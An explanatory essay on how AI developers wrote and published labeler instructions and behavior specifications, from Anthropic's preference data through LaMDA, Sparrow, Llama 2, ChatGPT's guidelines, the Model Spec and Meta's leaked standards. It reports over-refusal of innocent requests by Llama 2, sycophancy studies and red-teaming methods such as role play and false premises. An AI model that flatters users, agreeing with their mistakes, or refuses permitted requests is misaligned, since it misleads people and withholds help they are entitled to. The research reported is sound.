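| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% | Compares Latinos to rats |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% | Has anxiety and wants to be more comfortable around people |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% | Asks for the fastest way to lose ten pounds |
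| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% | Asks how to buy a slave |

The two categories about information made up more than two thirds of the sample. Obi and colleagues worry that a model trained on such data will see too few examples of justice or well-being to learn their nuances, which could matter if someone uses it in medicine or law enforcement. Their concern about coverage is reasonable, but the imbalance doesn't show that the labelers cared little about justice, because the category seems to depend mainly on what the user asked. The assistant replied only "Are you sure you want to do that?" to the person who wanted a slave, and the exchange still counted as an example of justice and rights.

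The second stage of the audit supports this interpretation. The researchers trained a classifier on their labels and applied it to the whole dataset, running it separately on the responses that labelers had chosen and those they had rejected. Human reviewers agreed with the classifier on 84% of a sample of 500 results. If labelers had favored some values over others, the mix of values in the two sets should have differed, but it was almost identical. Wisdom and knowledge accounted for 33.84% of the chosen texts and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and justice and rights for 1.76% of both.

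This doesn't prove that labelers were indifferent to values either. The two texts in a pair contain the same conversation and differ only in the last response. The classifier read at most 128 tokens of each, so in longer conversations it may not have reached the part that differed. The audit is therefore good evidence of what people discussed with the model, but only weak evidence of what they preferred in its responses.

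Reading individual labels also turned up a case in which a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and the response marked as chosen suggested changing the definition of a woman and using the word "Wombo" instead. Obi and colleagues cite this as a reason to audit such data before training on it. The label doesn't mean that anyone thought the response was good, because labelers in the red-teaming task picked the worse response, and the other became the preferred one by default, however bad it was. But the reward model still learns from the label, which nobody could have found by reading the instructions.

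### Agreement with the user

A team at Anthropic had already used the dataset to study what labelers rewarded. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, were interested in sycophancy, the tendency of a model to seek people's approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with their mistakes. They took a random sample of 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a model that predicts the labeler's choice from the features:

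$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if response $A$ has more of feature $i$ than response $B$, −1 if it has less, and 0 if there is no difference. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the feature matters to labelers, and the function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. The model predicted 71.3% of choices in data it hadn't seen. Anthropic's own 52-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%.

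Sharma and colleagues found that whether a response matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was one of the best predictors of whether a labeler would choose it. This remained true when they varied the details of the analysis, though it was not always the best predictor. The effect was small, since no single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, such as from 50% to 56%. Labelers also preferred truthful responses, other things being equal.

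No published instruction told labelers to favor agreement. Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful. In the Slack message, it also suggested that they ask the model why machine screws are important when cooking pasta, hoping it would learn to contradict them. Someone who read only this guidance would probably have predicted that labelers would reward the model for disagreeing when the user was wrong.

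However, the labelers may not have wanted flattery. In this dataset, the person who judged the responses was also the user. A labeler who believed that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and said so, would have thought a response that agreed was correct. The analysis can't separate a liking for agreement from an honest mistake like this. It also relies on GPT-4 to judge whether a response matched the user's views. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticizes research on sycophancy for not testing how people perceive the responses.

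Sharma and colleagues also tested judges who were not the users. They wrote prompts based on 266 common misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two responses, one that explained the mistake and one that agreed with it persuasively. The crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, tended to prefer the truthful response, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognize. Good writing was sometimes enough to make them prefer a falsehood, even though they had no belief of their own to defend.

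It is less certain that such preferences make the finished models sycophantic. Anthropic trained Claude 2's reward model partly on this data, and some kinds of sycophancy increased during the model's reinforcement learning. But the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 versions of openly available models at different stages of training. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, but it appeared in every version with further training. That further training can include example answers as well as preference comparisons, so the result doesn't isolate the labelers' choices as the cause.

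### Labels and instructions compared

Outsiders need both the labeler instructions and the labels, as the example of invented web links shows. Anthropic warned labelers that the assistant often made up websites, and told them to be very careful not to reward false information. Bai and colleagues report that labelers still often preferred responses with links that didn't work. Someone with only the instructions would think that Anthropic had trained its model to avoid fake links, while someone with only the labels could discover that the training had rewarded fake links, but might conclude that Anthropic wanted an assistant that cites websites and hadn't checked whether the sites existed. A reader with both can tell that the labelers departed from the instructions and measure how often.

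People can also use labels to investigate questions the developer hadn't thought of when it wrote the instructions. Sharma and colleagues worked at Anthropic, but researchers elsewhere could have done the same analysis because it used public data and a commercially available model. Obi and colleagues did their audit at Purdue University.

The labels don't show what the developer intended. Suppose an analysis found that labelers preferred responses that take a side on abortion to responses that set out both positions. Anthropic might have wanted this, been unhappy about it, or never considered it. The published instructions don't mention political topics, so they wouldn't show which was true, and neither would the comparisons, however many there were. An outsider could say that the training rewarded taking sides but couldn't fairly accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise.

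Bai and colleagues argued that developers should routinely share their alignment data. They accepted the argument that language models can do harm but thought that "no such argument can be made for alignment data". They expected some companies to refuse because their datasets contained conversations with customers, and recommended keeping alignment data separate from commercial data. Anthropic had avoided this problem by paying people to write the conversations.

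By the end of the year, Anthropic had changed its approach to harm. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an assistant that the company trained without any human labels for harmfulness. Anthropic instead used a short written list of principles and a model's own judgments of which responses followed them. One aim was to set out the desired behavior in "a simple and transparent form". Readers could now see what Anthropic wanted the model to avoid, which they could not learn from the earlier comparisons. For helpfulness, Anthropic still relied on labelers' comparisons.

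## Harm defined by written rules: LaMDA, Sparrow and Llama 2

Google wrote down what its model should avoid before Anthropic did. In January 2022, eleven months before *Constitutional AI*, it published a list of things that its conversational model LaMDA should never say. DeepMind, then a separate company under Google's parent Alphabet, followed in September with 23 rules for its agent Sparrow. Meta published categories of harm for Llama 2 in July 2023. All three developers had labelers judge safety separately from other qualities, so each had to decide what to do when the safest response wasn't the one people liked best.

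### LaMDA's safety objectives

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of models with up to 137 billion parameters. An appendix lists the rules, called "safety objectives", as 22 items under three headings. The first, risk of harm, includes dangerous activities, gratuitous violence, sexual content and personal information that could help a fraudster. The second is unjust treatment of people because of characteristics such as race, religion, disability or caste. The third combines harmful misinformation with "opinions likely to incite strong disagreement".

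Few people would object to a rule against instructions for human trafficking, but other items are plainly value choices. The list prohibits advice about medical issues, investments, taxes and insurance, even if the advice is correct. A developer who thought adults should get direct answers about their pensions would have allowed some financial advice. The list also prohibits content that promotes alcohol or gambling, and anything that readers could take as a position for or against a political party.

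Google's researchers started from the company's AI Principles, a public statement of its general aims, and worked out what safety should mean in a conversation. They describe themselves as a team with varied disciplinary, cultural and professional backgrounds. They offered their resulting list "for illustrative purposes" and expected to change it, but didn't explain why they included particular items or what they had rejected.

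To collect examples, Google had employees, volunteers and crowdworkers in the United States hold about 8,000 conversations with LaMDA. Participants were told to talk about anything, to raise a topic they considered sensitive, or to try on every exchange to provoke an unsafe response. The appendix prints the instructions for all three types.

Three labelers then read each response and answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether it violated each objective. Google counted a response as safe if at least two of the three answered "no" for every objective.

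Under this voting rule, a "maybe" counts the same as a "yes", so two labelers who are unsure about the same objective are enough to make a response unsafe. But if one labeler thinks a response is harmful, another thinks it is biased, and the third thinks it is misinformation, each objective gets two "no" votes. The response then counts as safe even though all three labelers objected to it.

Of 48,348 responses, 6,538 (about 14%) were unsafe. Google recorded harm in 5,570, bias in 2,560 and misinformation in 1,260, with some responses counted more than once.

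The 116 labelers were more varied than Anthropic's. About 41% were white, 27% Black and 15% Hispanic, Latino or Spanish, although all worked in the United States. Google also had four experts in fairness, user experience and machine learning judge 100 conversations, and used their answers to check the labelers' work. Coyne takes this kind of check as a clear sign that annotators are there to extend the designers' judgment. Such a check would tend to limit how far a varied group could change the result.

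### A filter before a ranking

Google used these labels for fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. It trained LaMDA to predict how labelers would rate its own candidate responses, and discarded any candidate whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It then ranked the rest by how sensible, specific and interesting they were, giving sensibleness three times the weight of each of the other two.

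A response that failed the filter was rejected however witty it was. The order of priorities is therefore clear, but its strictness depends on the threshold, which the paper doesn't give. Thoppilan and colleagues suggest that different applications might need different thresholds, depending on their risks and benefits.

Without safety training, larger versions of LaMDA were not much safer than smaller ones, but fine-tuning improved safety at every size. In one example, a user asks how to poison his girlfriend. The original model replies that poisoning is hard to prove, while the fine-tuned model tells him not to do it and asks what the problem is.

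Google published both its rules and some of the model's responses, so readers can compare them. Asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, the fine-tuned model answers that they should, with the same federal rights as a man and a woman. In the United States in 2022, this was arguably still an opinion likely to cause strong disagreement, though many readers would agree with it. Asked which essential oils to use for a kidney infection, the model recommends seeing a doctor and adds that oils may soothe an infection but won't cure it. That answer is sensible, but it is also a health claim, which the first heading rules out.

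Google gave both responses as examples of the effects of safety training. The researchers may have understood their rules less literally than they wrote them, or the filter may have missed these cases. Only the individual labels could help settle this, but Google had told participants it would not release the data.

A separate appendix contains the full instructions for rating quality and factual accuracy. Labelers checking facts were to answer "No" if a response contained anything that was "not general consensus based on Search", and "Not Sure" if they believed the matter was debated. Using search results as the test of accuracy is practical for someone with a few minutes per response, but a true claim that most websites get wrong would fail.

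Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. They merged all the objectives into one score, so gratuitous swearing counted as much as a guide to violent assault. They hadn't examined patterns of disagreement between labelers. They had written the objectives for American society, and thought that no single set could accommodate conflicting cultural norms. They recommended involving the communities that would use a system in collecting its data.

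### Sparrow's 23 rules

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind agent that answers questions and can search the web for evidence to quote. The researchers wrote Sparrow's 23 rules in ordinary language and asked labelers about each rule separately.

Some of the rules overlap with Google's, such as those on hateful comments and medical advice. Others concern what the agent claims to be, including "Do not pretend to have a human identity" and "Do not build a relationship to the user". Google's researchers had worried that people might mistake a chatbot for a person, but none of their safety objectives addressed this. When a user said they were depressed and asked what to do, the fine-tuned LaMDA replied that it watched stand-up comedy on Netflix. That reply would violate DeepMind's rules on what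 the agent claims to be. In DeepMind's (2022) announcement of Sparrow, by contrast, the agent was asked whether it would go to space and answered that it was a computer program and couldn't go anywhere.

The rule about human identity is harder to apply if a user asks why people sweat and the agent replies, "We sweat to cool down." One labeler might read "we" as a claim to be human, and another as a normal way of talking about the human body. Google's demonstrations include a harder case, in which LaMDA plays Mount Everest and recalls the first time Edmund Hillary "reached the top of me". The model is pretending to be something it isn't, but not a person. The rule doesn't settle either case, though anyone arguing about it can point to the word that needs changing.

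### Separate judgments of preference and violation

DeepMind collected two kinds of judgment from labelers. For preferences, they picked the best of several possible responses at the same point in a conversation. For violations, they received a rule, tried to trick the agent into breaking it, and judged whether they had succeeded.

If a user asks about a persistent cough and the agent confidently diagnoses asthma and recommends an inhaler, a labeler might prefer this answer to a vague one and still recognize it as medical advice. In a single comparison, the labeler would have to decide which consideration matters more, and the researchers would see only the choice. Separate questions let the researchers record both judgments and make the trade-off themselves.

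The researchers used two reward models to train Sparrow. One predicted which responses people would prefer. The other took the text of a rule along with the conversation and estimated whether Sparrow had broken that rule. During reinforcement learning, the researchers rewarded Sparrow based on a combination of the two scores, and also for brevity and correct formatting. They used both scores again to choose between candidate responses when Sparrow answered a question.

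In this design, a likely violation lowers a response's score, whereas Google's filter discarded the response. If people liked a response enough, it could in principle beat a less appealing one that was less likely to break a rule. The formula for combining the scores determined how well liked a response had to be to outweigh a violation. The labelers had no say in that formula, but DeepMind published it in an appendix, so others can examine and criticize it.

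When people tried to make Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time. According to DeepMind, they succeeded roughly three times as often with the original dialogue model, which was prompted with instructions and examples but had none of this training. For factual questions, labelers judged that Sparrow gave a plausible answer supported by its evidence 78% of the time. Such an answer could still be false, because it could accurately quote a mistaken website. These figures are for a 2022 research prototype, and the people attacking it were study participants rather than specialists in breaking such systems.

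### Llama 2's categories and its two reward models

Meta worked on a much larger scale and published less of its guidance. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports collecting more than a million comparisons for the chat versions of the model. Its appendix summarizes the labeler instructions instead of reproducing them.

The researchers organized their safety work around three risk categories: illicit and criminal activities, such as terrorism and theft; hateful and harmful activities, such as defamation, self-harm and discrimination; and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine, finance and law. They also listed ways of attacking the model, such as false premises, role play and deliberate misspelling, and had labelers write prompts that combined a risk with a method of attack.

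Meta told labelers that the example answers they wrote should not promote or enable crime, or behavior dangerous to the user or others. The answers also should not contain, promote or enable abuse or sexually explicit content. Meta made no exception for adults who asked for sexual content, whereas OpenAI, in its InstructGPT guidelines, had objected to it only if nobody had asked for it.

Meta told these labelers to put harmlessness above informativeness and helpfulness when a prompt could lead to a problematic answer. A good response would deal with any immediate danger first, then explain the risks, and then add further information if possible. For example, a response to someone who mentions having taken too many sleeping pills should first explain how to get emergency help. Candidates for the job had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers in a test that included sensitive topics.

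For the comparisons, labelers wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and indicated how strongly they preferred one. Meta gave separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. Its researchers explain that detailed instructions for making a bomb could be helpful and still unsafe. In the safety task, labelers also recorded whether each response was safe, which sorted the pairs as follows:

| Safety of the two responses | Share of Meta's safety comparisons |
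|---|---|
| The preferred response was safe and the other was not | 18% |
| Both were safe | 47% |
| Both were unsafe | 35% |

The table has no row for pairs in which the labeler preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. Meta left these out because its researchers believed that people would also prefer the safer response. This was a value choice made while preparing the data. If a labeler preferred a frank but unsafe answer about recreational drugs to a safe but useless one, Meta did not use that preference to train the safety reward model.

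For Llama 2, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because a single model can struggle to predict both. It added Anthropic's public harmlessness comparisons to the safety model's training data. Llama 2 therefore learned about harm partly from Meta's written categories and partly from people whom Anthropic had left to interpret "harm" themselves.

Touvron and colleagues published the rule that decided which reward model counted. If $R_s$ is the safety score of a response and $R_h$ its helpfulness score, the combined score during the final stage of reinforcement learning was

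$$R_c=\begin{cases}R_s & \text{if the prompt was tagged as risky, or } R_s<0.15\\ R_h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They then rescaled this score and subtracted a penalty for drifting from the original model. For an ordinary question about sharpening a kitchen knife, only helpfulness would count, whether a response had a safety score of 0.2 or 0.9. If someone had tagged the question as risky, the helpfulness score would not have counted.

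Meta's tests of the threshold show how much the system depended on those tags. At a threshold of 0.15, 89% of the responses that scored below it were unsafe, but they made up only 55% of all unsafe responses. The other 45% would have gone on to the helpfulness model unless their prompts were tagged. A higher threshold would have caught more unsafe responses but also treated more harmless ones as unsafe. Meta's researchers reported both figures, which gives critics specific numbers to dispute, but they did not publish the tagged prompts or the comparisons.

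The researchers also found that as they added more safety data, Llama 2 refused more innocent requests. It had trouble with prompts that contained alarming words, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas crack". Labelers who worry about unqualified advice and crime might not want this result, and nobody could have predicted its extent from the categories alone.

### What readers can dispute in a rule

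Suppose a user with a sprained ankle asks whether to take ibuprofen and gets a correct answer with the usual warnings. Under a general definition of harmlessness, such as the one in OpenAI's InstructGPT instructions, a critic would have to argue about whether the answer is likely to hurt anyone. The developer could defend almost any verdict while still accepting the definition.

The critic can be more specific about Google's list. It rules out health claims without exempting correct ones, so the critic can quote that item and propose an exemption for well-established information. DeepMind's rule against medical advice already allowed general medical information, so the dispute there is whether the answer is about ibuprofen in general or about this user's ankle. Meta's phrase "unqualified advice" is unclear, since no language model has a medical license and the summary doesn't explain what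 would make a model's advice qualified.

Readers can also notice what is missing from a list. For example, they can compare Google's objectives with DeepMind's rules and ask why only one of them forbids a chatbot to pretend to be human. An omission from a general definition is much harder to find, because a developer can later interpret a word like "harm" however it wants.

DeepMind found some evidence that specific rules also help labelers. Their agreement score was 0.53 for specific rules and 0.37 for a general rule against causing harm. Some of the gap may exist because violations of certain rules are easy to spot. The higher agreement also doesn't show that the specific rules express better values. Two labelers can agree that a response gives medical advice while both think the agent was right to give it. In that case, they disagree with the people who wrote the rule, who have published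 their decision.

With separate rules, developers can ask different people about different things, as Coyne recommends. Deciding whether a response claims to have a body mostly requires careful reading. Recognizing an insult based on caste requires knowledge that many Americans lack. Whether a chatbot should express political opinions is arguably a question for a representative group. However, Google sent every objective to the same pool of labelers. DeepMind called its rules preliminary and wanted policy makers and social scientists, among others, to help write better ones.

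A list can also be too specific to catch some harms. Thoppilan and colleagues give the example of a model that rarely refers to women as chief executives when it talks about management. Glaese and colleagues found that Sparrow could show biases across many responses even as it learned to follow the rules. A labeler who reads one response at a time would miss such patterns, because a single story about a male executive breaks no rule.

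## ChatGPT's reviewer guidelines, the Model Spec and leaked labeler instructions

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by February 2023 it faced complaints that the chatbot was politically biased. On 16 February it published part of its guidelines for the people who rated ChatGPT's answers. Researchers had published earlier labeling instructions to explain their experiments, but OpenAI released this excerpt to defend a product. In 2024 it began publishing the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave rather than how labelers should judge them. Meta also had detailed rules for its chatbots, but outsiders learned about them in 2025 only because Reuters obtained a copy.

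### The 2023 excerpt

OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) explained that the company fine-tuned ChatGPT using "reviewers", its name for labelers. They rated possible answers to a range of example prompts, and the model generalized from their ratings. The reviewers' guidelines outlined a few categories and weren't meant to cover every request. OpenAI also met the reviewers every week to answer questions and clarify its guidance. As in its earlier projects, some of the standard that reviewers applied therefore came from conversations that outsiders had no access to.

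The excerpt, *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*, covers topics that OpenAI called "tricky". The Verge's *As conservatives criticize 'woke AI,' here are ChatGPT's rules* quotes a list of inappropriate content that includes hate speech, harassment, incitement to self-harm, text meant to arouse sexual excitement, and attempts to influence the political process. If a user asked for pornography, ChatGPT was supposed to reply "I can't answer that", as Kopytoff (2023) reported in *'I can't answer that'*.

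The excerpt is dated July 2022, four months after the InstructGPT paper, whose evaluation instructions did not treat requested sexual content as harmful. The two documents served different purposes, since InstructGPT was for companies building their own products and ChatGPT was for anyone. But readers who had both could see that OpenAI treated sexual content differently in each.

Another part of the excerpt covered "culture war" topics, such as abortion, homosexuality and transgender rights. ChatGPT was to offer to describe the views of different people and movements, and to break loaded questions into simpler factual ones where possible. It was not to side with a political party or judge a group of people as good or bad, but it was generally to comply if a user asked it to write an argument for something. OpenAI's example was an argument for using more fossil fuels, which ChatGPT was to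 provide "without qualifiers".

The exception was for "inflammatory or dangerous" requests, which OpenAI defined as those promoting ideas, actions or crimes that had led to massive loss of life, such as slavery or genocide. ChatGPT could describe what historical defenders of slavery had argued, but not argue for slavery in its own voice. Where to draw this line was a value choice, since air pollution from burning fossil fuels also kills people, and another developer might have asked for a warning to accompany an argument for using them.

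These rules also didn't make clear how to handle some ordinary requests. For example, a resident might ask for a letter urging neighbors to vote against a new runway. The letter is the kind of argument ChatGPT was supposed to write, but it is also an attempt to influence the political process. A reviewer with only the quoted rules would have had to guess which one applied.

### What the excerpt could settle

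According to The Verge, OpenAI was apparently responding to right-wing commentators who accused ChatGPT of being "woke". One of their examples was ChatGPT's refusal to write an argument for using more fossil fuels. Anyone who read the published guidelines could tell that this refusal went against OpenAI's instructions. The company told its reviewers not to favor any political group, and described any bias that emerged anyway as a bug.

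But outsiders couldn't tell from the excerpt why the model refused. Reviewers might have marked down one-sided arguments despite the rule, or because another guideline led them to. The model might also have generalized incorrectly from ratings that followed the guidelines. Outsiders would have needed the ratings and the rest of the guidance to distinguish these explanations.

They would also have needed earlier versions. Kopytoff reports that OpenAI updated the guidelines in December 2022, after learning from the launch, but doesn't explain whether the released text includes the changes. Either the fossil-fuel example was already there in July and ChatGPT had failed to learn it, or OpenAI added it in December, perhaps to correct behavior its earlier guidance had encouraged. Boucher (2023), in *Response to OpenAI's How AI systems should behave, who gets to decide*, found it odd that the document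 was older than the product. He also complained that OpenAI had promised transparency about its intentions and progress, when he wanted to know its methods.

OpenAI called the excerpt "a portion" of its guidelines. The rules reporters quoted concern how ChatGPT should handle a difficult request. They don't cover how a reviewer should choose between two flawed answers, which the trade-off rule in the InstructGPT paper did. That paper also included a survey of its labelers, whereas in the 2023 post OpenAI said only that it was working on a way to share demographic information about its reviewers. It also promised to give them clearer instructions about bias and controversial figures.

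### From labeling guide to public specification

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), first published as a draft on 8 May 2024, stated that the company intended researchers and data labelers to use the document as guidelines when creating data for RLHF. OpenAI had not yet used the text in that form, but parts of it came from documentation already used for RLHF. The accompanying announcement, *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), repeated this plan and added that the company would explore how far models could learn directly from the document.

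OpenAI's draft therefore made some existing guidance public, though it didn't mark which passages labelers had already used. The draft divided the guidance into broad objectives, such as benefiting humanity; rules, such as complying with the law; and defaults that customers or users could change. OpenAI acknowledged that the objectives give only "a partial order on preferences", meaning that they determine which of two actions is better only in clear cases.

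Many of the defaults came with sample answers. In one example, a user asks why they get dizzy when they stand up too quickly. The better answer explains that a sudden drop in blood pressure typically causes this, lists some reasons for the drop, and recommends seeing a doctor about severe or frequent symptoms. The worse answer only tells the user that they have orthostatic hypotension, the medical name for such a drop. A labeler could learn from this pair that OpenAI wanted useful medical information without a confident diagnosis.

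OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe most of the later revisions up to August 2026, and Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes the one that followed on 29 October.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | First draft, with objectives, rules and defaults |
| February 2025 | More emphasis on customization and the freedom to discuss controversial ideas |
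| September 2025 | A top level of rules that nobody can override in a conversation; principles for agents |
| October 2025 | Broader guidance on mental health and emotional reliance on the model |
| December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| August 2026 | Clearer guidance on teenagers and false premises; a section on the model's capabilities and limits |
| October 2026 | Reorganization around five values; removal of most detailed style guidance |

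The five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* explains that faithfulness means understanding what users, developers and OpenAI want, not just following their words. In Infobae's example, a model helping someone compare job offers may consider that they once mentioned wanting predictable hours, provided it states the assumption and lets them correct it.

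### What the Model Spec added

The largest addition is the "chain of command", which determines whose instructions the model should follow when they conflict. A company building a tutoring service might tell the model to give pupils hints but not solutions. If a pupil then demands the solution, the model should keep giving hints, because developers' instructions take priority over users'. The InstructGPT researchers had recognized that a customer and the customer's users may want different things. OpenAI had now published a rule for such conflicts, and critics could dispute it.

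By October 2025 the Model Spec's chain of command had five levels. Root rules come from OpenAI and override everything else. Below them are system, developer and user instructions, followed by guidelines, which the model can set aside if the context suggests that someone would want it to. For instance, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.

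OpenAI also made commitments in the Spec about its own conduct. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes one, which is to optimize answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. Labeling instructions had little reason to include such a commitment, because it covers decisions that no labeler could make.

Successive versions also let outsiders follow a value choice over time. In 2023, OpenAI told reviewers to accept a one-sided argument for fossil fuels when a user asked for one. In the 2024 draft, it wanted the model to take an objective point of view by default and give the strongest reasoning for each significant perspective. By March 2026, only an explicit instruction could override the default of objectivity. According to Infobae, the October 2026 version keeps this approach and adds that the model shouldn't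 assume a user wants a particular perspective because it thinks they would like to hear it.

Such a history helps people decide what to complain about. Interconnects' *OpenAI's Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* welcomed the first draft because it gave people some basis for judging whether ChatGPT's strange behavior was intended or a side effect. The 2023 excerpt did this for a few political topics, but the Spec covers far more. OpenAI has placed the Spec in the public domain, so other developers can copy or adapt it.

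OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world on how the company's models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed some of the text where they didn't and released the data. OpenAI went further towards involving affected groups than it had with InstructGPT, but it still wrote the document first and decided which objections to act on.

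### What labelers saw

The Spec doesn't include the text that labelers saw. In 2026 OpenAI described it as "an interface, not an implementation", written mainly for people and not for models. Dozens of employees have contributed text, and staff from legal, communications and global affairs, among others, have commented on it. OpenAI said that much of the writing simplifies existing work on behavior, safety and policy and organizes it better. The Spec is therefore probably clearer than the documents behind it, but a labeler's actual instructions may contain distinctions that were simplified or left out.

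OpenAI traced InstructGPT's excessive hedging partly to an instruction missing from the excerpt it printed, which shows why omitted details can matter. The 2024 Spec listed "Express uncertainty" among its defaults, which few people would object to, but the default doesn't specify how strongly training rewards expressions of doubt. That strength determines whether a model learns to admit doubt when it should or to hedge about everything.

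Labelers also need guidance on comparing bad answers. One answer to a question about a tax form might be polite but contain a small error, while the other is correct but lectures the user about paying on time. The Spec discourages both faults, but a labeler has to decide which is worse. The levels of authority don't fully settle this, because they determine who may override an instruction, not how serious each violation is. A minor breach of a root rule could do less harm than a serious breach of a guideline.

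OpenAI publishes few examples and chooses them to make a principle clear. They usually pair a compliant answer with a violation to show where the line is. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz compared the October 2026 text with its predecessor and criticized many of the new examples for having answers that several considerations already support. He argued that such examples don't teach a reader or a model what to do in difficult cases. By contrast, the comparisons that OpenAI released in 2020 included cases in which its labelers had disagreed. The Spec contains OpenAI's preferred answers without the judgments used to train the model.

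In the October 2026 version, OpenAI also removed material that might have helped readers check its training. Infobae reports that the company retired most of its detailed style guidance because it wants the model to adapt to each user's language, culture and preferences, based on feedback and context. Mowshowitz noticed that sections on loving humanity and being curious were also removed, and objected that these were not matters of style. OpenAI may be right that one tone can't suit everyone, but relying on users' feedback could also encourage sycophancy. If OpenAI's training still favors a particular tone, readers now have less text to compare it with.

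### The claim of consistency

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) stated in its 12 February version that the public version "may not include every detail" but was "fully consistent with our intended model behavior". The October 2025 version contained the same sentence. In March 2026, OpenAI explained that the Spec is not a complete account of its training or of "every internal policy distinction", but maintained that the document was fully consistent with the behavior it intended.

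That March statement is the latest clear confirmation of the claim. CNA and Infobae both report that OpenAI's models do not yet fully reflect the October 2026 version. Neither says whether OpenAI still considers the public text fully consistent with its intentions, but neither suggests that the company has withdrawn the claim.

Even if it still stands, the claim is weaker than it may appear, because an internal policy can be consistent with a public one and still settle questions that matter to users. For example, the public policy might call for helpful medical information without a diagnosis, while an internal policy allows the model to give drug doses to adults but not to anyone it suspects is under 18. The two don't conflict, and many people would support the internal rule, but a 19-year-old whom the model mistook for a minor would have no way to learn why it didn't answer.

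Outsiders can't easily show that the claim is false either, because it concerns what OpenAI intends, and the company acknowledges that its models sometimes behave differently. A model that flatters a user has violated the Spec, but the cause could be OpenAI's secret preference for flattery, a fault in the training data or a failure to generalize. Only internal documents could show that OpenAI wanted something it hadn't published.

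OpenAI gives several reasons why its models may not follow the Spec. It usually writes the document to describe behavior up to three months ahead, so training may lag behind the text. No training process can cover every situation, and a model may learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons. Training can also accidentally teach behavior that contradicts the Spec. When that happens, OpenAI aims to correct either the behavior or the document. Outsiders could check for such a mismatch with Anthropic's invented web links because they had both the instructions and the labels.

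### Evidence that OpenAI used the document

OpenAI's description of how it uses the Spec has changed. In May 2024 it planned to give the document to labelers. By February 2025 it said it was training its models to align with the Spec's principles, but it didn't explain how much of this involved labelers. In 2026 it described a "shared framework" for training, evaluation and governance, and said that different behaviors often require different training methods. After the October revision, CNA reported that the company was exploring new methods to help models internalize the principles.

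These statements about the Model Spec are credible, because OpenAI has revised it for more than two years and probably wouldn't put so much work into a document its staff ignored. But they don't link any passage to a particular set of labels or model. The InstructGPT paper at least disclosed that labelers' priorities had differed between training and evaluation, while readers of the Spec don't know whether the same is true now.

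OpenAI has published more about its tests. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, describes a set of difficult prompts that models helped generate and experts reviewed. In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, which is meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible with a small number of scenarios. OpenAI found that newer models complied more often than older ones and considered the improvement genuine, but it acknowledged a small distortion because it had measured older models against policies that came after them.

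Researchers can also run such tests without the company's help. *SpecEval* (2025) examines how to measure whether models follow their developers' published specifications. Being testable by outsiders is an important advantage over the 2022 instructions, which outsiders could read but would have struggled to turn into a test of a whole product.

A high score still wouldn't prove that OpenAI had trained a model on the Spec. Most developers want their models to refuse to help with bombs and to answer questions about dizziness sensibly, so a model never trained on the document could follow much of it. A model could also score low because its training failed, even if OpenAI had used the document. Tests can show users what to expect from a model, but finding the cause of a failure requires the instructions, the labels and some record of how the developer used them.

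### Meta's content standards

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. It set out what behavior staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. The report didn't show how anyone had applied the standards to particular labels. Under the standards, acceptable answers were not necessarily ideal or even preferable. They only had to meet a minimum, whereas a labeler comparing two answers has to decide which is better.

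The provision that caused the most anger allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman told Reuters that the company should never have allowed such conversations. He said the examples were mistaken and contrary to Meta's policies, and that the company had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Meta declined to share the revised document.

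The standards also prohibited hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people because of protected characteristics. They included, as an example of an acceptable response, a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. This provision is easier to compare with what Meta had published about its labelers. In the Llama 2 paper, two years earlier, Meta had listed discrimination in its category of hateful and harmful activities. It had also told labelers to keep abuse out of the example answers they wrote.

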